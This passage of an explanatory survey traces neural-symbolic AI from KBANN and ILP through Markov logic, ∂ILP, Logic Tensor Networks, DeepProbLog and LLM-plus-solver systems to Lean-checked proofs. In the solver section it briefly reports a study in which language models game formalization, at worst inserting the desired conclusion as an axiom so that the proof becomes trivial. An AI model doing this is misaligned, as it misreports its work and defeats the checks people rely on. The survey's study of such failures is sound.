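λ sets the strength of the penalty. Moving a weight by 1 adds a penalty of 0.5λ, moving it by 3 adds 0.9λ, and moving it further adds almost nothing more. Training can therefore completely change a few connections when fitting the data requires it, while small, scattered changes are penalized relatively heavily. The penalty mainly made trained networks easier to interpret, and Towell and Shavlik left it out of their reported experiments.

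Networks could still be trained when some of their units had no usable slope. Towell and Shavlik describe a system by L. M. Fu that used such units for alternatives. Fu put these units and the units with a usable slope in separate layers and trained each type with a different method. The system did well in a study of medical diagnosis, but it could not benefit from later improvements to backpropagation because it depended on its own training procedure.

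Bader and Hitzler wanted the logical consequences of existing knowledge to guide learning. For example, if a network contains the rule that owners can sell, a record of Mary selling a book should help it learn who owns what. They knew of no system that achieved this in any way.

### Few applications and the impasse of 2005

Bader and colleagues wrote in 2004 that every application of connectionist inference they had seen was a toy example. A year later, Bader and Hitzler concluded that the field's conceptual approach "has now reached an impasse". The general argument that logic and neural networks have complementary strengths had been enough to justify the research until then, but they thought that progress beyond propositional logic now needed concrete uses to drive it. Existing systems were used to study general principles and were mostly unsuitable for real data beyond propositional logic.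 Bader and Hitzler still expected further advances to build on the existing theory.

KBANN was more than a toy system, since researchers applied it to protein structure and process control as well as DNA. But Besold and colleagues are too generous when they cite it as part of the evidence that combining rules with examples works better than either alone, especially on "real-world, noisy, unstructured data". KBANN's DNA sequences were real, but they all had the same length within each task, biologists had aligned them on a known reference point, and Towell and Shavlik did not add errors to them.

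These systems had few applications partly because of their other problems, since a system that cannot take in hospital records will not find users in hospitals. The lack of applications also helped hide those problems. The even-and-odd program that Bader and colleagues used for the Core Method contains no typing errors unless someone inserts them, while work with hospital or bank data would soon have exposed the system to such errors. Bader and Hitzler pointed to bioinformatics and to text and web mining as fields with growing amounts of data that mixed symbols, statistics and noise.

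### Too little data and computing power?

A rival explanation attributes little of the failure to the systems' designs. In *Neuro-symbolic Models in AI* (2025), Lappin pointed out that early neural networks and early symbolic systems both stayed small, largely because hardware was weak and there was little digitised data for training and testing. If so, other systems of the time could not have handled noisy, mixed data either. Towell and Shavlik's plain network for promoters had 23 hidden units and about 5,000 weights. Whatever logic a system uses, connecting just 100 hidden units to every pixel of Mary's X-ray takes 26 million weights, and training them takes a large collection of labelled X-rays.

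The researchers' own reports give this view some support. Towell and Shavlik ran most of their splice-junction tests on 1,000 of the 3,190 examples because of "processing constraints". Bader and colleagues argued that real applications would need parallel hardware, because simulating a neural network on a few processors loses the speed of parallel computation. SHRUTI did run on parallel computers, but it lacked a large store of everyday knowledge, which is also a shortage of data.

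But better hardware helps some of the encodings only a little. The next table shows what a designer gains from a thousand times as many units.

| What the units represent | Gain from a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|
| Ground atoms of two-place relations | About 32 times as many people |
| Instances of a rule with three variables | 10 times as many people |
| Every subset of the atoms, as in the basic first-order Core Method | 10 more atoms |

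A faster computer does not change the 60% chance that ten facts are all correct. More data would not have preserved KBANN's advantage either, because the plain network outperformed it on the largest splice-junction training sets.

Recent results also suggest that a shortage of data and computing power was not the only obstacle. Lappin reviews studies that built symbolic structure into modern neural networks, which had far more of both. Two of the studies added syntax trees to the language models BERT and RoBERTa. Most gains were one or two percentage points, though one task with unfamiliar text showed gains of two to five. Such gains tend to shrink as the unmodified network gets more training data, much as KBANN's did. One medical study did better, raising the overlap between predicted and actual brain aneurysms from 0.916 to 0.968. This evidence is indirect, since a syntax tree is not a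 logic program. Lappin finds more promise in systems that keep the network and the reasoner separate, but calls this conclusion a conjecture. Lappin also credits recent advances to radically new network designs as well as to data and hardware, so design may be part of the explanation too.

### What other methods did with the same data

Other methods of the period ran on similar computers and often used the same datasets, so they offer a fairer comparison than modern systems do. The closest was inductive logic programming (ILP), a family that includes FOCL and Aleph and learns rules with variables from examples and background facts. Like the neural-symbolic systems, ILP needed people to supply the symbols. But it keeps the variables in its rules and stores only the facts that are true, so it does not need ten billion units.

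Strict ILP looks for rules that cover every positive example and no negative one, which makes it very sensitive to wrong labels. If 5% of labels are wrong, a correct rule that covers 50 examples has only an 8% chance that all of them are labeled correctly. Practical programs relax the requirement. In França's tests, for example, Aleph used a 70% threshold, which a correct rule would pass almost every time at that error rate.

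ILP researchers also shifted their aim from synthesising programs to discovering knowledge in data. *Inductive Logic Programming for Relational Knowledge Discovery* (Lavrac, Dzeroski and Numao, 1999) describes this shift and credits it with producing techniques of practical use. ILP had already been used to study drug design and protein structure by 1994, while neural-symbolic researchers were still looking for suitable uses in 2005.

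The ILP system Aleph beat CILP++ on relational data more often than it lost, but FOCL, another ILP system, did worse than KBANN on the promoter data, where weighted sums of DNA letters have an advantage.

Statistical methods avoid the multiplication of errors in a simpler way. Gary Stormo's method, one of two by biologists in the promoter comparison, counts how often each letter appears at each position and adds up the scores for a new sequence. A mismatch lowers the total but does not by itself rule the sequence out. Towell and Shavlik found KBANN more accurate, but with 1,000 splice-junction examples its lead over PEBLS, a refined form of nearest-neighbour classification, was marginal. PEBLS's designers had reported only four errors on the promoters, a result that Towell and Shavlik could not reproduce. The comparison may also have put decision trees at a disadvantage, because Towell and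 Shavlik did not prune them. Pruning cuts off branches that rest on too little evidence, and is a decision tree's main protection against noise. Towell and Shavlik saw no sign that their networks were fitting accidental details of the training data, so they took no steps against it for any method.

None of these methods could have processed Mary's note or her X-ray, so the shortage of data and computing power is a strong explanation for why the systems did not handle mixed input. It is a weaker explanation for why they did not handle relational facts that contain errors, because ILP programs running on 1990s computers could learn rules with variables and allow for exceptions without representing every possible fact as a unit.

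## Probabilistic and differentiable logic with learned perception

Four later designs made logic easier to apply to data such as X-rays. Markov logic networks treated first-order rules as uncertain, and differentiable ILP learned rules by gradient descent. Logic Tensor Networks gave statements degrees of truth, and DeepProbLog connected an image classifier to a logic program.

### Markov logic: a weight for every rule

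Richardson and Domingos, in *Markov Logic Networks* (2006), attached a weight to each formula of a first-order knowledge base. The result is a probability for every possible world, meaning every complete assignment of true and false to the ground atoms:

```
P(world) = (1/Z) · exp( sum over rules i of w_i · n_i )
```

Here n_i is the number of instances of rule i that hold in that world, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each broken instance of a rule with weight w makes a world eʷ times less probable, other things being equal. One of their examples is the rule that friendless people smoke, with a weight of 2.3, so each friendless non-smoker makes a world about 10 times less probable. This approach is close to Pinkas's penalty logic, but with variables. All instances of a rule share one weight, so what the system learns from Mary's case also applies to John.

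The test used a database about a university computer science department, with 3,380 facts taken mostly from its web pages. Four volunteers wrote 96 rules, such as "students are not professors" and "if a student is an author of a paper, so is her adviser". Many of the rules have exceptions, and together they contradict one another. The task was to predict who advises whom in one research area after training on the other four. The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if the system ranks every true adviser-student pair above every false one.

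| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Volunteers' rules with learned weights | 0.215 |
| Volunteers' rules without weights | 0.059 |
| Naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier | 0.054 |
| Rules learned by CLAUDIEN, an ILP program | 0.048 |
| Bayesian network | 0.015 |

Adding weights to the same rules more than tripled their score, to 0.215. Richardson and Domingos attribute the still-low score partly to gaps in the database.

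Grounding makes the network very large, because it needs a node for every possible ground atom. This department had 4,106,841 of them, of which fewer than 0.1% were true. Standard training uses random sampling to estimate how often each rule holds across all possible worlds. The sampling had not converged after 24 hours, and Richardson and Domingos estimated that full training would take between 20 and 400 days. They switched to an approximation that predicts each atom from its neighbours in the data, which took about 15 minutes. People and programs still had to supply the system's atoms.

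### Learning the rules by gradient descent

In a Markov logic network the rules usually come first and training finds their weights. Evans and Grefenstette (2017), in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, used gradient descent to find the rules themselves. Their system, ∂ILP, works in four steps:

1. The user supplies a template that limits the form of the rules, and the system generates every rule that fits it. Each rule has exactly two conditions.
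2. Two rules define each new relation. The system gives a weight to every possible pair of rules and converts the weights into probabilities.
3. It applies all the candidates to the facts for a fixed number of rounds. It multiplies the values of a rule's two conditions, and averages the results of the different pairs according to their probabilities.
4. It compares the values of the labelled atoms with 1 or 0 and sends the error back to the weights.

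The third step is a softened version of the consequence operator T_P, repeated as in C-IL2P. Suppose the only choice is between two rules, "the recipient owns the object" and "the giver owns the object". With both weights at 0, each rule has a probability of 0.5. The first rule makes owns(mary, book) true and the second does not, so the atom has the value 0.5. If its label is "true", one step of gradient descent with a step size of 1 moves the weights to 0.5 and −0.5, which raises the probability of the first rule to 0.73. When training ends with nearly all the probability on one pair, the user can read the rules off without a separate extraction method.

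∂ILP solved all 20 of the error-free test problems, which concerned numbers, lists, families and graphs. Metagol, a leading ILP program, solved 17. However, many runs of ∂ILP failed. Each problem was tried from 200 random starting points, and for recognising multiples of three, only 10% of these led to a correct rule. Evans and Grefenstette point out that the training data are enough to identify the successful runs.

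They then moved a share of the positive examples to the negative group and a share of the negative examples to the positive group. The table gives the mean squared error on correctly labelled test data, where always answering 0.5 would score 0.25.

| Problem | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undirected edge | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.032 |
| Member of a list | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.013 | 0.034 |
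| Less than | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.071 |
| Connectedness | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.079 | 0.250 |
| Son | 0.000 | 0.065 | 0.171 | 0.400 |
| Predecessor | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.117 | 0.425 |

This result is much better than França's for CILP++, though the problems are far smaller. Evans and Grefenstette contrast it with strict ILP, but a program that accepts exceptions, such as Aleph, would have been a fairer comparison.

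Memory is the main limitation. The largest part of the calculation stores this many numbers:

```
3 · n · C · (number of rule pairs),     n ≈ (number of relations) · C²
```

C is the number of individuals and n is the number of ground atoms, so memory grows with the cube of C. One small example in the paper, with two relations, four individuals and 8 × 58 = 464 rule pairs, requires storing about 184,000 numbers. With a hundred individuals, it would require 2.8 billion numbers, or 11 gigabytes at standard precision. With a thousand, it would require 11 terabytes.

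To save memory, ∂ILP allows relations with at most two arguments, so the user can express gives(x, y, z) only by treating each handover as an individual with its own giver, recipient and object. *ANDRE* (2026) needs no templates. It learns whether a rule should include, negate or omit each possible condition. *ANDRE* reports that the method scales to large knowledge bases and is robust to wrong labels, which would remove the two main obstacles to this kind of learning.

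### Logic Tensor Networks: degrees of truth

Luciano Serafini and Artur d'Avila Garcez introduced Logic Tensor Networks in a 2016 paper of that name, and a longer paper, also titled *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020), sets out the full system. The system represents each individual as a list of numbers, which may be measurements or learned values. Each predicate is a function, often a neural network, that turns an individual's numbers into a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Confusingly, the designers call this link between symbols and numbers "grounding", and use "instantiation" for replacing variables.

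A rule about all individuals needs one overall degree of truth. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026), which applies the method to records such as loan applications, gives the usual formula for n individuals with degrees u₁ to uₙ:

```
for all:   1 − ( (1/n) · sum of (1 − u_i)^p )^(1/p)
```

The designer chooses p, which controls how strict "for all" is. Suppose the rule "owners can sell" has degrees of truth of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 for three people. With p = 1, the formula gives the average, 0.63. The result falls to 0.47 with p = 2 and 0.19 with p = 10, because the one exception counts for more. Training adjusts the predicates, and any learned values for individuals, to make the rules and the labelled examples as true as possible.

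This design has no separate unit for each ground atom. The same predicate network evaluates every individual, including new ones, and produces similar outputs for similar individuals. It therefore has the advantage of distributed representations that C-IL2P and SHRUTI lack.

In exchange, logic loses some of its exactness. If "Mary owns the book" is true to degree 0.5, so is "Mary does not own the book". Under the commonly used product rules, "she owns it or she does not" then has degree 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75, although it is always true in classical logic and has probability 1 in a probabilistic system. As *NeuPSL* (2022) explains, the modeller also has to choose the fuzzy operators and the formula that combines the rules. These choices can affect whether a system learns a relation. When Evans and Grefenstette computed "a and b" as the product ab in ∂ILP, 96.5% of runs learned the grandparent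 relation. Taking the smaller of a and b reduced this to 61%, and a third standard formula, max(0, a + b − 1), reduced it to zero.

Multiplying many degrees of truth can also cause numerical problems. The product of a thousand degrees of 0.9 is about 10⁻⁴⁶, which is too small for a standard 32-bit floating-point number. *Zero-Shot Conditioning of Score-Based Diffusion Models by Neuro-Symbolic Constraints* (2023) describes a later version, LogLTN, that uses logarithms for greater stability.

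In 2019, Federico Bianchi and Pascal Hitzler tested Logic Tensor Networks on first-order deduction. According to *Deep deductive reasoning is a hard deep learning problem*, a survey from about 2024, the network trained in roughly 20 seconds and could combine axioms in ways that were not in its training data. But its precision was 0.7, so about three in ten of the conclusions it classified as true were wrong, and the survey rates its scalability as very low.

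### DeepProbLog: an image classifier inside a logic program

Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, left the logic outside the network. They started from ProbLog, a language for logic programs whose facts have probabilities, and let a neural network supply some of those probabilities. Their main example trains the system on pairs of handwritten digits, labelled only with the sum. Nobody tells it which digit either image shows. The program needs one rule:

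```
addition(X, Y, Z)   if   digit(X, N1), digit(Y, N2), Z = N1 + N2
```

The network reads an image and returns ten probabilities, one for each digit. Suppose that the images show a 0 and a 1, so the label is 1. The system first grounds the program, but only for this question. That leaves two ways to get a sum of 1, namely 0 + 1 and 1 + 0. It then turns them into a circuit of additions and multiplications:

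```
first image:    P(0) = 0.8     P(1) = 0.1     other digits: 0.1 in total
second image:   P(0) = 0.2     P(1) = 0.6     other digits: 0.2 in total

P(sum = 1)  =  0.8 × 0.6  +  0.1 × 0.2  =  0.48 + 0.02  =  0.50
```

The training error is E = −log P(sum = 1). To reach a weight θ in the classifier, the error passes through the circuit and then through the network:

```
∂E/∂θ  =  ∂E/∂P(sum)  ·  sum over digits i of  ∂P(sum)/∂p_i · ∂p_i/∂θ
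```

For example, P(sum = 1) contains the term 0.8 × 0.6, so its slope with respect to the first image's P(0) is 0.6. When the network assigns a higher probability to the second image being a 1, it therefore gets a stronger training signal to classify the first as a 0.

The classifier converts a score for each digit into a probability. The error signal for each score is the digit's current probability minus its probability once the sum is known. Of the 0.50 above, 0.48 comes from 0 + 1, so given the sum, the first image is a 0 with probability 0.48/0.50 = 0.96.

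| | Current probability | Probability given the sum | Error signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First image is 0 | 0.80 | 0.96 | −0.16 |
| First image is 1 | 0.10 | 0.04 | +0.06 |
| First image is another digit | 0.10 | 0 | +0.10 |
| Second image is 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | +0.16 |
| Second image is 1 | 0.60 | 0.96 | −0.36 |
| Second image is another digit | 0.20 | 0 | +0.20 |

Gradient descent raises the scores with a negative signal and lowers the rest. The signal has the same form, y − t, as the correction at KBANN's output units, except that the logic program computes the target t. The addition rule has no weights, so training cannot damage it as it could damage the rules in KBANN and C-IL2P.

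Manhaeve and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with an ordinary image network that chose directly among the 19 possible sums.

| Training pairs | Ordinary network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 93.5% | 97.2% |
| 3,000 | 78.3% | 92.2% |
| 300 | 23.6% | 67.2% |

As with KBANN, the rule helped most when data were scarce, although DeepProbLog's results with 300 pairs varied widely from run to run. Unlike KBANN on splice junctions, DeepProbLog kept its lead on the largest training set, perhaps because the rule of addition has no exceptions. By reusing the trained classifier in a changed program, DeepProbLog also added two-digit numbers with 93.4% accuracy without further training, while an ordinary network trained on 15,000 such sums reached 60.9%.

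### A noise model that learns its own error rate

In another experiment, Manhaeve and colleagues replaced some of the labels with random sums from 0 to 18. One version of the program described this noise explicitly. With probability r the label is random, and otherwise it is the true sum:

```
P(label) = (1 − r) · P(sum) + r/19
```

If r is 0.2 and the classifier gives the labelled sum a probability of 0.001, the two terms are 0.0008 and 0.0105. The chance that the label is genuine is then about 7%, and the correction to the classifier shrinks to about 7% of its usual size. KBANN's cross-entropy, in contrast, corrected a confident answer just as strongly when the label was wrong as when it was right.

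| Labels replaced | Ordinary network | DeepProbLog | DeepProbLog with noise model | Learned value of r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 87.9% | 95.8% | 96.0% | 0.21 |
| 60% | 52.7% | 92.9% | 94.1% | 0.62 |
| 80% | 8.8% | 46.4% | 73.2% | 0.80 |

Gallant's factory model of 1987 needed a known error rate for every instrument, whereas this program estimated the rate from the data. The program also combined raw images, rules with variables and a measured tolerance of wrong labels, which no early system in the comparison had done. The experiment was an easy test, because random errors cancel out over thousands of examples. Consistent errors, such as a clerk always misreading a 7 as a 1, would be harder to detect.

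### What the later designs kept

| Design | Kept from the early systems | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Markov logic networks | A node for every ground atom; a cost for breaking a rule | A separate weight for each instance of a rule |
| ∂ILP | Grounding; repeated use of the consequence operator | Rules written by hand |
| Logic Tensor Networks | Backpropagation through rules | Strict truth values; a unit for every ground atom |
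| DeepProbLog | The logic program and exact reasoning | Rules stored as trainable weights |

All four stopped requiring statements to be simply true or false during learning, but they replaced that requirement in different ways. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, contrast DeepProbLog's probabilities with the fuzzy truth values of Logic Tensor Networks. They treat the choice as an open question, since it can affect both the training signal and what the system learns.

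Researchers also disagree about whether logic belongs in a separate module or inside the network. *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?* (Hamilton, Nayak and colleagues, 2022) describes a trend towards separate, communicating modules for learning and reasoning. Yet in its review of language applications, the systems that met most of the field's goals had logic compiled into the network. DeepProbLog keeps the two separate, and its results support that design for tasks where the rules are certain and only the perception needs training.

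### The cost of exact probabilities

DeepProbLog has to find every way its facts could lead to an answer. For one-digit addition, building a circuit took about 0.01 seconds and evaluating it took 0.002 seconds. For a simplified poker game, the largest program in the tests, building took 1.3 seconds per example and evaluating took 0.05 seconds. Manhaeve and colleagues saved time by storing circuits for reuse, so one-digit addition needed only 19 circuits, one for each sum. Even so, learning to sort took 11 seconds when the training lists had two numbers and 245 seconds when they had six.

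This gets harder as the numbers get longer. The sum 9 can come from 10 pairs of digits, 99 from 100 pairs of two-digit numbers, and a sum of fifteen nines from 10¹⁵ pairs of fifteen-digit numbers. That is too many to list, but we can still compute the exact probability by working from right to left, as in school arithmetic. Each position depends only on its two digits and on whether the previous position produced a carry, so there are 100 × 2 = 200 combinations per position, or 3,000 for fifteen positions.

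*DeepProofLog* (2025) uses this method, known as dynamic programming, in its addition experiments. It also describes a version that uses policy gradients, a reinforcement-learning technique that rewards successful sequences of steps, with a logic program to rule out invalid ones. Sampling this way avoids listing every proof but does not guarantee an exact answer.

Dynamic programming works here because each position passes only a single carry to the next. A program about a social network, where everyone's habits may depend on everyone else's, does not divide so simply. Exact inference in general Markov networks is #P-complete, as Richardson and Domingos note, so it is at least as hard as the SAT problems that Pinkas's networks failed on. Better algorithms can therefore make exact inference practical for many useful programs, but probably not for all of them.

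Exact inference also cannot repair poor perception. If a classifier reads 99% of digits correctly, it reads all 30 digits of two fifteen-digit numbers correctly only 74% of the time. Long sums provide fewer labels. *DeepProofLog* uses each of its 60,000 training images once, so there are 30,000 sums of one-digit numbers but only 2,000 sums of fifteen-digit numbers.

### Right answers from wrong symbols

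A system that learns symbols only from final answers may learn the wrong ones. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. Suppose that every training pair for addition contains one even and one odd digit. A classifier could read each even digit as one too high and each odd digit as one too low:

```
image:      0  1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9
reading:    1  0  3  2  5  4  7  6  9  8
```

The two errors cancel, so every training sum is correct. But when the system is given two 4s, it classifies them as 5s and outputs 10. Ordinary training data prevent this particular shortcut by including pairs of equal digits. Since two 4s must add up to 8, the system can only fit the data consistently by classifying a 4 as 4.

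Evans and Grefenstette had already seen such a case in 2017. They had ∂ILP learn to map images to numbers while it learned the predecessor relation, and it mapped the image of n to 9 − n. This turned "one less" into "one more", a relation the program already had. They found this an intriguing illustration of how arbitrary symbols are. In a system that has to explain its decisions, it would be a serious fault, because every step of the explanation would name the wrong digit.

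In one task, Manhaeve and colleagues trained a digit classifier on sets of three images, with only the information that the third digit was the sum of the first two. The classifier soon labeled every image 0, which satisfies the rule because 0 + 0 = 0. One of the two remedies they tried was to add a penalty to the training error that is 1 if the classifier always gives the same digit and 0 if it uses all ten equally often. With this penalty multiplied by 2, the classifier still collapsed. At 4 it sometimes learned the right digits, and at 8 it consistently did.

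The penalty cannot detect a swap. A classifier that reads n as 9 − n still uses all ten digits, so its penalty is zero on a balanced set of images. Preventing swaps requires a few direct labels, which Manhaeve and colleagues tried in a task with two coins. Each image was labeled only by whether the coins showed the same side, but some examples also had a heads or tails label for one coin. They ran each setting 100 times.

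| Examples with an extra label | Intended meaning learned | Another consistent meaning | No solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 33% | 56% |
| 5 | 40% | 21% | 39% |
| 10 | 92% | 1% | 7% |
| 20 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

Ten extra labels almost solved the problem, but the symbols in that task had only two values. In the poker task, four out of ten runs still failed even though a tenth of the examples included a label for a card that was otherwise hidden. In some of the failed runs, the model confused queens with aces, and in others it classified both queens and kings as kings.

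These remedies date from 2019, but the problem persists. Belle and Marcus, citing 2023 work by Emanuele Marconato and colleagues, warn that networks may learn properties other than the intended ones and call this "certainly a concern today". Logic can narrow down what the symbols mean only as far as the training examples distinguish one meaning from another. Developers cannot detect the error from accuracy on the final answers, so they have to check the intermediate symbols against some labelled examples.

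The early systems mostly avoided this danger because people supplied their symbols, although training could shift the meaning of KBANN's hidden units.

### Networks trained to perform deduction

Another line of research drops the separate reasoner and trains a network to draw logical conclusions by itself. *Deep deductive reasoning is a hard deep learning problem* compares twelve such systems. A conventional reasoner can generate as many correct training examples as needed. Researchers hope that a network would be faster than such a reasoner and cope better with errors in the facts.

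The survey assesses whether each system can produce conclusions or only judge those it is given, and whether it still works when the names change. Logic does not depend on names, so the same conclusions follow if every "owns" becomes "possesses". None of the twelve systems could both produce conclusions and handle new names. The best at handling new names had 52% to 96% accuracy and accepted about a thousand statements, while practical uses might need a million. Others reached 99% or more, but only with a fixed vocabulary and small inputs. The difficulty with new names is the old problem of variable binding, which SHRUTI's designers had solved by hand for a restricted set of rules.

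The survey also describes two failed experiments by its own authors. For EL+, a fairly simple logic, their recurrent networks did only slightly better than guessing. For RDFS, a still simpler logic in which each statement has a subject, a relation and an object, they tried pointer networks, which build their output by selecting items from the input. When they scored complete statements, fewer than 10% were correct. An earlier study had given promising results, but it had scored individual symbols, including the blanks that made all the inputs equally long.

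Part of the difficulty is that, for some logics, any exact method needs exponential time in the worst case. When a network learns deduction in these logics from perfect training examples, generating the examples or training the network must therefore be slow, unless the network makes mistakes. Otherwise, the two steps together would be a fast exact method. This limit does not explain the failure on EL+ and RDFS, which conventional programs handle efficiently.

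These results come from fairly small networks, each trained on one kind of logic, and they are a poor guide to what large language models can do in 2026. Belle and Marcus describe combining language models with symbolic solvers as an entirely new class of approaches. They also call the models' own reasoning "brittle and unreliable", but the study they cite for this is from 2022, several generations of models ago.

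## Language models paired with solvers and proof checkers

In systems that pair language models with symbolic solvers, a large language model, which is a neural network trained to predict text, translates a problem into a formal language. A separate program then solves the formal version exactly. Unlike most earlier hybrids, these systems do not store the rules in the network, and they do not need to pass an error signal through the logic as DeepProbLog does. *CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) traces the pattern to three systems from 2023: Logic-LM, LINC and SatLM.

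The solver performs exact inference with variables, so the network does not have to bind them. The language model also takes over much of the work of the expert who supplied the symbols for KBANN and SHRUTI. None of the early systems could read a doctor's note about Mary such as "No fever. Mother had pneumonia last year." A language model can translate it into "not fever(mary)" and "pneumonia(mother-of(mary))", though it may make mistakes.

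### From text to formula to answer

Take a short problem: "Only the owner of a book may sell it. Anyone who receives a book as a gift owns it. John gave Mary the book. May Mary sell it?" A correct translation is:

```
1.  for all y, z:      if may-sell(y, z) then owns(y, z)
2.  for all x, y, z:   if gives(x, y, z) then owns(y, z)
3.  gives(john, mary, book)
question:   may-sell(mary, book)
```

The solver adds each possible answer to the three statements and looks for a contradiction. Statements 2 and 3 show that Mary owns the book. Statement 1 makes ownership necessary for selling but not sufficient, since Mary might also need a licence. Neither answer causes a contradiction, so the statements don't determine the answer.

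Now suppose that the language model misreads "only" and reverses the first rule:

```
1.  for all y, z:      if owns(y, z) then may-sell(y, z)
```

| Translation | Adding "Mary may sell it" | Adding "Mary may not sell it" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | No contradiction | No contradiction | The text does not settle it |
| First rule reversed | No contradiction | Contradiction | Yes |

The second answer is a valid deduction from the wrong premises. The solver would have rejected a formula with a missing bracket, but it cannot detect a well-formed rule with the wrong meaning because it never receives the English text.

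*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) classifies other errors of this kind, such as dropping a negation, confusing John with Mary, or turning "not (A and B)" into "(not A) and B". In the most blatant case, the model adds the desired conclusion as an axiom, which makes the proof trivial.

### When a solver helps

*When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) tested the language model GPT-4o with and without a solver. Without one, the model used chain-of-thought, writing out its reasoning in ordinary language before answering. The table gives the best result with a solver on each task.

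| Task | Chain-of-thought | With a solver |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic with one input hidden and the answer given | 90.3% | 87.8% |
| School arithmetic with large numbers | 69.1% | 78.0% |
| Logic-grid puzzles, easy | 77.9% | 96.8% |
| Logic-grid puzzles, hard | 8.9% | 62.1% |
| Drawing conclusions from everyday statements | 81.8% | 27.4% |

In a logic-grid puzzle, the clues determine which house has which owner, pet, colour and so on. With six houses and six features, each feature can be arranged in 720 ways, which gives about 10¹⁷ arrangements in total. A solver can try a value and backtrack when it finds a conflict, whereas GPT-4o tended to deduce one step after another and lost track. The everyday statements required little search, but they left out connections that any reader would fill in. A solver needs every connection stated explicitly, and GPT-4o often failed to supply the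 missing ones.

GPT-4o's score also depended heavily on how it translated the puzzles. He and Wang gave it one example in which each sentence of a puzzle was followed by its own line of code. This raised its average score from 38.1% to 71.7% with the same solver. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the sizes of these gaps are out of date, but the reasons for them are not specific to it.

### Proof checkers in mathematics

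Mathematics suits this design because its statements are precise and don't depend on noisy data such as blurred photographs or manually typed records. It has also produced the most striking results. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs, and its checker accepts or rejects them. The checker doesn't have to find the proof, so a language model can propose the steps, and bad ones waste only time because the checker rejects them.

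*Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems*, published by OpenAI in 2022, described a neural prover for Lean that solved a variety of school competition problems, including two adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry followed in January 2024 and solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems. Its symbolic engine derives everything it can from a diagram. If that does not produce a proof, the language model suggests an extra point or line, and the engine tries again. Later that year AlphaGeometry 2 and AlphaProof, which searches for proofs in Lean, together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. People had translated those problems into formal language by hand, so the systems were not tested on translation.

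By autumn 2026 AI systems were proving research-level theorems. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, reports that in September an internal Anthropic model formalised a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard had been formalising a different proof himself. The theorem was the last item on a well-known list of 100 theorems to formalise, which had served as a benchmark for 20 years. Anthropic's proof was 13 million lines of code. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to check it, and he succeeded only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

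In October OpenAI released results on hundreds of open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that a result took an average of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, and that many of the proofs come with Lean versions. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 372 problems out of about 4,000 that the model had attempted. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%, and 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof.

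Then, in December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that every smooth space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere is smoothly equivalent to it. Two spaces have the same topology if a continuous map with a continuous inverse connects them. They are smoothly equivalent if some such map and its inverse are also smooth. For example, y = x³ is smooth and has a continuous inverse, but the inverse isn't smooth because it has no finite slope at zero. One exception is enough to refute the conjecture, but proving that a space is an exception requires showing that no smooth map with a smooth inverse connects it to the sphere.

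According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof of the conjecture's negation, with its standard axioms and no steps left out. OpenAI's six accompanying papers also make claims that the Lean proof does not cover, such as that infinitely many exotic four-dimensional spheres exist. The lead paper gives a second argument for the main result, using Khovanov homology. Morrison, who helped develop the ideas behind that argument, pointed out in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026) that it had no Lean proof yet, "so maybe it is nonsense!" Morrison has started a public project to write one.

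### What a checked proof guarantees

A successful check shows that the proof follows from the formal statement, the definitions and the axioms. Whether the formal statement has the intended meaning is a separate question. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard illustrates this with a plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
for all natural numbers a, b, c and n:   if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ
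```

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If the condition read "n ≥ 3 and n < 3", no number would satisfy it, so Lean would accept a one-line proof.

An expert can spot either error in a short statement, but some statements are very long. The company Axiom used AI to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. He regards the proof itself as the best evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the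 theorem false.

Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that had Lean code by mid-November, the code proved something other than the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the accompanying code proves only one of its corollaries. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have thought it did. *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) therefore begins with whether the Lean statement matches the conjecture without hidden assumptions.

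The checker is also a program and can contain bugs. Buzzard mentions a soundness bug in Lean that could have let a false proof through.

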